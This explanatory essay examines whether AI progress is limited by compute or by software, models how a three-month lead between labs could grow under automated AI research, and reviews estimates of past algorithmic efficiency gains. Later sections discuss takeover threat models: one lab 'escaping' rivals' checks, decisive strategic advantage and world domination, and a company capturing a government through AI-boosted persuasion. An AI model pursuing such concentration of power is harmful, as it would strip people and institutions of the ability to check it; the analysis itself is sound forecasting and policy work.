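# Compute limits, software gains and whether one AI lab can outrun its rivals

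## What does it mean for AI progress to be limited by compute or by software?

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power, or "compute", and when developers find better ways to use the compute they have, through new designs, training methods and data. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier labs, do both, and they now use AI for part of the search for better methods. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the speed of progress will depend on whatever that research runs short of. Labs with similar hardware should stay close together if the shortage is of chips for testing ideas, but if good ideas are scarce, the lab with the best AI researchers could leave its rivals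 behind.

### How a lab improves a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the network predicts text well or completes tasks successfully. To improve this process, a researcher usually starts with a small test of one change, such as a different internal layout for the network (its architecture) or a stricter filter on the training text. The researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it, then compares them. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison at a larger size, because some changes that help a small model do little for a large one, and others help only large models. The best changes go into a final training run, which can occupy a large data centre for months and produces the model that the lab releases or uses in-house. Staff then use that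 model in the next round of research, where it writes code, runs experiments and increasingly proposes them.

Whether compute limits AI progress depends heavily on how much small trials reveal about large models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that had used less than a thousandth of the compute. But it isn't clear that this works for every kind of discovery. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers this question crucial, because if the most important ideas can be recognised only in large trials, no lab can find them without a lot of compute, however clever its researchers are.

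Experiments and other exploratory work already account for most spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs behind released models. They found shares of about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

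Training compute here means the computation used to train the models a lab ends up using or releasing. Experiment compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas, and inference compute is used to run models after training, including those that work as AI researchers. All three use the same chips, so a lab that uses more chips to run AI researchers has fewer left to test their ideas. This trade-off is no longer hypothetical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

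### Measuring chips and methods on one scale

Methods are harder to count than chips, so researchers measure them by the chips they save. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

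Multiplying the hardware by the efficiency gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a lab doubles its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency, its effective compute rises sixfold. It can then train a model that would have needed six times its original hardware with the old methods. A rival that bought no chips could match it by raising efficiency sixfold, which is why software offers a route to a lead.

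The measure is convenient but rough. Some advances, such as the tuning on human feedback that turned text predictors into assistants, save little compute but make a model useful for something new. It also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, whereas Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past gains have mostly favoured large models. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the lab gets more compute. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of known methods that are of no use until then.

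### The software loop

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If the copies are good enough to do AI research, their discoveries let the lab train a better model or run more copies, which leads to further discoveries. This feedback, on a fixed stock of chips, is called the software loop.

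In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the passage, dispute that this is certain. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and research may run short of some input other than intelligence. Either could slow progress even after AI has taken over all the work.

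The first reason progress may slow is that new ideas get harder to find, which Forethought illustrates with a deliberately simple example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power that a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, because the easy discoveries are gone. The two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, the resulting four researchers need four and a half months. Each step takes 50% longer than the one before, even though the workforce has quadrupled and no human has slowed the process.

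Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last: two, then three, then four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take two months, then a month and a half, then a little over a month. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is physically impossible. The example shows only that progress speeds up as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

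Economists summarise this race using the returns to software research, or r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the slowing example r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one about 1.7. If r is above 1, a fully automated software loop can keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. Many writers call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's best guess for r in AI research on fixed hardware was a range from 0.5 to 2, which extends both below and above 1.

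When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a lab can still make rapid progress. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Forethought calculated a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year. It thought this was perhaps similar to the yearly gain that the best AI systems were then getting from chips and software combined.

The other obstacle is a shortage of some input that AI researchers can't replace. Human judgement and data are two candidates. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers have become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall pace. The candidate that matters most for competition between labs is experiment compute, because a lab can't know whether a training method works without testing it.

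How much such a shortage slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input caps output, so a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if research labour and compute are related in this way, the loop fizzles out for lack of compute, however much labour AI adds. One reply, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. This reply is a good one if small or medium-sized experiments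 are informative enough, but it is much weaker if researchers have to test their ideas near the size of the largest models, because those models grow as efficiency improves.

### Two labs with the same chips

Suppose two labs have equal stocks of chips, but one has clearly better AI researchers. If progress is limited by how many experiments a lab can run, the lab with better researchers soon has more promising ideas than it can test. Its researchers choose experiments more wisely, which helps somewhat, but both labs run about the same number of experiments and learn at roughly the same rate. They stay close, and a lab that wants to get ahead has to buy more chips.

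If insight is the limit, better researchers find better algorithms sooner, those algorithms yield still better researchers, and the advantage compounds. A rival goes through the same loop from a lower starting point. The leader's advantage can be measured as a time lead, which is how many months later the rival reaches the leader's current level, or as a capability gap, which is the ratio of the two labs' effective compute at one moment. When progress accelerates, the capability gap widens even if the time lead stays at a few months.

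Here, a leader "escapes" when its capability lead grows so large that rivals can no longer check it. This matters beyond the AI market because one hope for safety is that many comparable AI systems in different hands will check one another, which depends on none of them escaping. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties, within and across countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had already devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed.

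Reality may lie between the two cases. Forethought thinks a compute shortage would probably not slow a software explosion until efficiency had risen by a few orders of magnitude. A leading lab might therefore pull ahead for a while before the shortage slowed it. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, is more sceptical, arguing that AI does improve AI but without a fast takeoff. Lambert also sees two or perhaps three labs consolidating into an oligopoly. A few labs could keep one another in check while remaining too far ahead for others to catch up.

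### What the argument takes for granted

Unlike the imagined labs, real labs don't have equal compute. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of compute in late 2025, and judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI that year. OpenAI had also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. When research is limited by how many experiments a lab can run, a lab with more compute can do research faster, so a compute shortage helps the best-equipped lab stay ahead instead of keeping the labs level. But the compute available to a lab can change quickly. For example, SpaceX, which builds its own AI models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

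The case for a runaway leader also assumes that the leader's methods stay private long enough to matter. Denain and Wu note that rivals can learn from publications and rumours, train on a frontier model's output, study its behaviour for hints of how it was built, or hear that something is possible and concentrate on that. Labs take this risk seriously. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

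Leaks help trailing labs more when experiments take a lot of compute, because a lab that knows the answer can skip the trials that produced it. But Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that learned a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

Finally, how far a leader can pull ahead depends on how much its software can still improve. Near the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, r falls towards zero no matter who does the research, so the leader slows down first and its rivals narrow the gap. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that power could end up with a single company if the software explosion is large enough for the front-runner to get very far ahead. If the best possible methods were only ten times better than today's best, a leader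 could never be more than tenfold ahead of a rival that had the same chips and kept using today's methods, and its lead over a rival that kept improving would be smaller.

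## When does a faster research loop turn a small lead into a large one?

While software still has plenty of room to improve, how far a leader gets ahead depends on how fast labs progress once AI does the research. Suppose two labs have the same chips, neither learns anything from the other, and one is three months ahead. Those three months may amount to a slightly better model if both labs are progressing slowly, or to a thousandfold difference in effective compute if they are progressing very fast.

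### Two labs on one curve

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a standard equation from growth economics to AI research. In this equation, the growth of a lab's algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on how much research the lab does and on how high A already is. The parameter λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of discovery. The parameter β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as A rises.

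Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research rises in step with A and the equation simplifies to

dA/dt = k × A^(1+p), with p = λ − β

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that depends mainly on the lab's chips. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β, so p is positive when r is above 1 and negative when r is below 1. Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of experiment compute, so what follows describes a loop limited only by a shortage of ideas.

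With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the extra researchers raise its growth rate by about 52% and the harder ideas cut it by about 29%. The net effect is a growth rate roughly 7% higher, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8. The harder ideas then slow growth more than the extra researchers speed it up, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before.

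In the equation, a lab's speed depends only on the level it has already reached, not on the date, so once the rival reaches the leader's present level, it progresses as the leader did from there. Both labs follow the same curve three months apart, and the time lead stays at three months whether r is above or below 1. The capability gap, however, does change. Because the labs have equal chips, the gap is the leader's A divided by the rival's, which is also the factor by which the leader has improved in the past three months.

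The faster efficiency doubles, the larger the advantage from a given time lead. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold efficiency gain since GPT-2, which works out to one doubling about every nine months. At that pace, a three-month lead gives an efficiency advantage of about 26%. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would give an eightfold advantage.

### What three months are worth

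When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. With r at 1.2, A is proportional to 1/T^10, where T is the number of months the leader has left before that date and the exponent, 10, is 1/p. A rival three months behind has T + 3 months left, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is ((T+3)/T)^10.

| Leader's months to blow-up (T) | Time to the leader's next doubling | Capability gap |
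|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 months | 1.6 times |
| 24 | 7 weeks | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 24 days | 9 times |
| 6 | 12 days | 58 times |
| 3 | 6 days | 1,000 times |

The blow-up is an artefact of the model, and some real ceiling will stop growth first. Even a thousandfold gap would require the leader's algorithms to improve by a factor of about a million between T = 12 and T = 3. If they reach a ceiling before then, the gap never gets that large, and the rival reaches the same ceiling three months after the leader.

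The starting pace also matters. On this curve, a lab whose algorithms double every nine months is still about eleven years from the blow-up and more than ten from a ninefold gap. Full automation would have to speed up research about elevenfold to put the leader at T = 12 immediately. This comparison is rough, because growing numbers of chips and researchers contributed to the historical pace. Still, it suggests that an r slightly above 1 turns a small lead into a large one quickly only if research is already very fast.

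If r is 0.8, A grows in proportion to t^6.7, where t is the number of months since the curve's zero point, and never blows up. With the rival at t, the gap is ((t+3)/t)^6.7. The leader has 4.4 times the rival's effective compute when the rival is 12 months along, but only 1.4 times when the rival is 60 months along. The leader is still three months ahead, but three months of progress multiplies effective compute by less and less. A loop that starts fast and then slows can therefore give the leader a sizeable advantage for a while. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and the gap stays constant.

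The numbers depend on λ and β separately, as well as on their ratio. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.2, the gap is 3.8 times at T = 12 and 64 times at T = 3. It is also unclear which kind of curve the labs would be on, since Tadepalli puts r at 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and r may not stay on one side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not do so forever, so a gap could widen while growth speeds up and narrow when it slows, even if the time lead stays the same.

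### Would the gains stay in one place?

The assumption that two labs learn nothing from each other is convenient, but people were arguing about whether it is realistic long before modern language models. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), in which one AI would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours.

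The case for "local" was largely technical. AI programs in 2008 had little in common, and Yudkowsky observed that nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new program because it was easier to let the program learn from examples. Two AIs that each formed a concept of an apple would represent it differently, so they couldn't easily share it. Improvements to source code would be similarly hard to trade between systems with different designs. An AI could modify itself much more easily than it could sell the modification, so the gains, and any further gains built on them, would stay with the AI that made them.

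Hanson thought this was true of visionaries' prototypes but not of commercial technology. New technologies appear in many forms and then converge on a standard design, and competitors then make smaller changes to it. Groups that share a standard can also share improvements, and people who start from scratch rarely beat them. Hanson expected leaks and shared sources to limit inequality between developers, and suggested that those who feared a rival would succeed first could exchange shares.

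Hanson's view of AI design has held up better than Yudkowsky's. The leading labs now build similar neural networks and train them in similar ways, so a method that helps one lab will often help another. But a lab can keep a method secret even when its rivals could easily use it. Yudkowsky's conclusion might therefore still hold because of secrecy, although the original reason for it has weakened.

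Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson concluded that it was "quite unlikely" that one team would find a new design powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination within a few weeks. One commenter replied that this argument doesn't cover nation-states, which may begin with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Frontier labs now fall somewhere between a tiny team and a nation-state. Such an advantage is less implausible for a company that already does a large part of the relevant research than for an unknown team.

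Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side of the argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving some of Hanson's points and adding new ones. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one. In his "slow takeoff", world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that is much faster than growth of 3% a year, at which output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

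If Christiano is right, a lab is unlikely to jump from ordinary AI to overwhelming AI on its own, because its rivals will have systems nearly as good. But smooth progress doesn't guarantee that labs stay close together. The curve for r = 1.2 has no jumps, and a three-month lead on it still grows into a ninefold gap.

### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a decisive lead?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such a lead could arise without a sudden takeoff, which many people had thought necessary. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and still put the chance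 that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the world as it was thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939 would very probably have beaten the combined forces of 1910, and iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then, and at 100 times faster, about four months should be enough. Leads of these lengths are fairly common among technology companies.

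Kokotajlo acknowledged that this is an argument by analogy, and the analogy has weak points. One critic noted that the Germany of 1939 depended on foreign trade and supplies that the world of 1910 couldn't have provided, so its army might have collapsed soon after arriving. A company with a thirty-year lead would also be much smaller than a country with one.

The other half of the argument is that a project could keep its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public discoveries, but each also keeps some of its own private. The project with the most private discoveries is then ahead of all the others, even if it accounts for a small part of total progress. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, since spies and the organisations they infiltrate would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project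 and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

Critics replied that a lab that sells its technology earns money for more research, while one that keeps it to itself may fall behind, especially if AI is making the rest of the economy grow quickly. Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments could support a project for several years without a profit. A lab can also sell the use of a model without selling the methods behind it, as frontier labs do, so secrecy loses it less income than the critics supposed. The trailing projects might form a coalition, but Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult and thought a successful coalition would in effect be one more project that could gain a decisive advantage.

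Kokotajlo gave up the argument because of a different flaw, not because of these objections. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage) explains that the original essay confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a lab has ten secret ideas and its rivals find ten a month, it is a month ahead. If its rivals speed up to a hundred a month, the same ten ideas put it only about three days ahead.

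Kokotajlo illustrates the correction with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead at the top. The two-lab model gives the same result, but the capability gap here is a ratio, whereas the distance between the cars is a difference. When two cars accelerate steadily, the ratio of the distances they have travelled shrinks towards 1, as the gap between labs does when r is 0.8. The ratio grows only if the percentage growth rate rises.

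Kokotajlo then adds a strong wind that pushes both cars equally hard, to represent public ideas that both labs can use. Suppose the wind supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration, just as 90% of the leading lab's new ideas are public and only 10% come from its own researchers. The leader may gain a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Its relative advantage shrinks too. If one lab has 110 ideas and another has 100, and both absorb 900 public ones, the leader's advantage falls from 10% to 1%.

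Whether a leader can keep its advantage through an acceleration depends heavily on how much of its progress it makes itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. That figure isn't based on a calculation, but the direction seems right, because the more a lab relies on its own discoveries, the closer it comes to the two-lab model, in which the time lead doesn't shrink. How far real labs are from that case depends on how fast methods leak.

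The correction also leaves open which kind of lead gives a lab power. A reader of the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called the original model "a bit janky". If power follows the capability gap, then between two labs with equal chips and no leaks, acceleration makes the leader more dangerous every month, even though its rival never falls further behind in time.

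### How large a gap would count as escape?

Nobody has established how large a capability gap must be before rivals can no longer check the leader. Kokotajlo borrowed a measure from chess, where a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. By a similar standard, a lab's lead would be large enough if the lab would probably prevail against all the others together. That seems a sensible test, but nobody knows how to convert effective compute into such a rating. One reader commenting on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* proposed an upper limit, reasoning that an AI controlling more than half the world's economic output could probably win by force alone.

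The number of rivals matters too. Suppose four labs each have the same chips as the leader but are three months behind. If that delay produces a ninefold gap in efficiency, the leader has more than twice as much effective compute as the four combined. If efficiency doubles only every nine months, the leader has less than a third of their total. A three-month lead therefore doesn't threaten a well-coordinated group of rivals at the slower pace, but it might at the faster pace.

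A very large ratio of effective compute can exaggerate how differently two labs perform. In the r = 1.2 case, when the leader has nine times the rival's effective compute, its algorithms' percentage rate of improvement is only 25% higher. When it has a thousand times as much, the rate is twice as high. Most of the gap comes from three months of rapid compounding, and very little comes from the difference in the labs' current pace.

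Extra effective compute also can't replace every kind of ability. The simplest growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and so separates efficiency, which lets a lab run more AI researchers, from capability, which determines the tasks they can do. Running nine times as many copies of a model won't complete a task that is still beyond AI.

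AI's research ability may also improve faster than its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms, from broad ones that affect the rest of the world, and argue that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones keeping pace. A lab might then be far ahead in designing training methods but only slightly ahead at running a business or planning a military campaign. To threaten a state, it would also have to turn its software into physical capabilities, such as factories and armies, which take time to build.

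Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, rather than fighting a war against it. A modest lead in persuasion could then matter more than a thousandfold lead in effective compute. In a reply that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano considered a decisive lead plausible for a major world power but not for a company. That distinction would matter less if a company could gain control of a government, or if a government took over the leading lab.

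How much a leader's growing gap matters also depends on what its rivals need to check it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Once the Soviet Union had a working bomb, it could begin to deter an attack without matching the American arsenal. If some fixed level of AI capability is also enough for deterrence, a rival three months behind reaches it three months after the leader, and a leader that wants to exploit its position has to act before then. But if defence requires near-parity, as it might when one lab's AI is searching for flaws in software that another lab's AI is trying to protect, reaching the leader's level of three months earlier will not be enough.

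## Where have past gains in algorithmic efficiency come from?

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. A three-month lead gives an efficiency advantage of about 32% if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 78% if they improve tenfold. Tadepalli found that the rate of improvement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software loop would keep accelerating, more than all the other inputs combined. The source of the gains also matters, because a lab can outrun an equally equipped rival only through improvements that don't need more chips.

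### What is left after counting the chips

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capability has risen, subtract the part that growth in training compute can explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. Any such residual also includes the effects of whatever the researchers left out or measured badly.

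Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its number of adjustable parameters, N, and the amount of text it was trained on, D:

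L = a/N^x + b/D^y

Here a, b, x and y are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, so that a model from 2020 counts as bigger than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. They took the growth rates that best fit the data as their estimate of algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is close to a threefold gain a year, the usual historical baseline.

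Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a more practical measure of capability, METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. Within these families, ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8.

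Time horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year, which would have required about 14 times more compute each year without better methods. Training compute grew only about fourfold, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. The estimate also covers post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model on human feedback or reward it for solving problems. But it assumes that two families of openly available models are typical, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

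Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, has since proposed a much higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's best guess for all of training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is a judgement based on several earlier studies, and Ho acknowledged that it might change from day to day.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study left out post-training, where a single advance can be large. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Progress may also have sped up since 2023. Several of the newer studies also use a different method. They pick a level of capability and track how little compute the models that reach it have used over time. This method is easy to understand, but it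 leaves few models to compare, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, progress over a year would be 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

The wide intervals overlap, so the three estimates don't contradict one another. They also share a problem. The 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

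### How compute can pass for better algorithms

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method, using an example like this one. A lab adopts a new architecture in 2018, then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. The new architecture is twice as efficient as the old one at 2018 sizes and twenty times as efficient at 2025 sizes. Algorithmic efficiency measured against the old architecture therefore rises tenfold between 2018 and 2025 without any new invention.

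If the mistake had been made, models of the same size from different years would perform equally well, but compute and methods improved together, so there are few clean comparisons. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose. They also warned that extending their trend over nine years, which gives a 22,000-fold gain, ignores the possibility that some methods help only large models.

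Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that possibility by training models with and without particular innovations. Their baseline was the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. They compared it with the transformer, introduced in 2017, which relates all the pieces of a passage to one another and underlies today's language models. They also tested five kinds of smaller change:

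- activation functions, the simple operations that the network applies between its layers of multiplication
- positional encodings, which represent the order of words
- normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range
- learning-rate schedules, which set how large the adjustments are at each point in training
- optimisers, the rules for making those adjustments

Most of the smaller changes saved less than half the compute, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

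They found much of the rest by training models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's error, above a floor that no model can get below, fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^−0.067. These exponents imply that the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer to reach the same error, by a factor that grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Removing several newer components from a modern transformer barely changed how quickly it improved with compute, which suggests that those components help by about the same factor at any size.

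In their study, a change in how developers divide training compute also mattered more at larger scales. An influential 2020 analysis had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that they should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 training budgets. At the same budgets, they estimated a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers and 2.6 for everything else, for a total gain of about 3,360 since 2012. The switch and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with 10^16 operations, roughly a millionth of a 2023 budget, the total gain over the same period may be only 20-fold.

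The 3,360-fold total is uncertain because nearly all of it is extrapolated from experiments that used less than a ten-thousandth of a 2023 training budget. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. They may also have understated how common scale-dependent changes are. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, they took a twofold gain from the literature and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain keeps growing with compute, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

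Forethought also estimated how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had not grown. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach results, which extended to 2025, it found that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it actually did, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed level of compute came from the invention of the transformer.

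Measured efficiency gains also depend on which older method researchers compare with, and this matters for competition between labs. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size. Every leading lab already uses transformers, so the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs adds to measured algorithmic progress every year without putting any of those labs ahead of the others.

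### How much of the progress is better data?

The residual also includes improvements in training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that these improvements explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 trained on a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, which is much closer to the tasks used to test models.

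Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about things nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Labs also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy replicas of websites and software to train models in. Two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs as far as Millidge could tell.

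Millidge offered this as an insider's impression, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

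This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some of the advantage from better data could therefore shrink as models get larger, while the advantage from the transformer grows. Their experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by experts, which are central to Millidge's case.

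Synthetic data creates a further problem for the residual. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like better software even though someone had to train the large model first. Epoch AI thinks data probably accounts for most software progress, but doubts that it explains all of the measured gains, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

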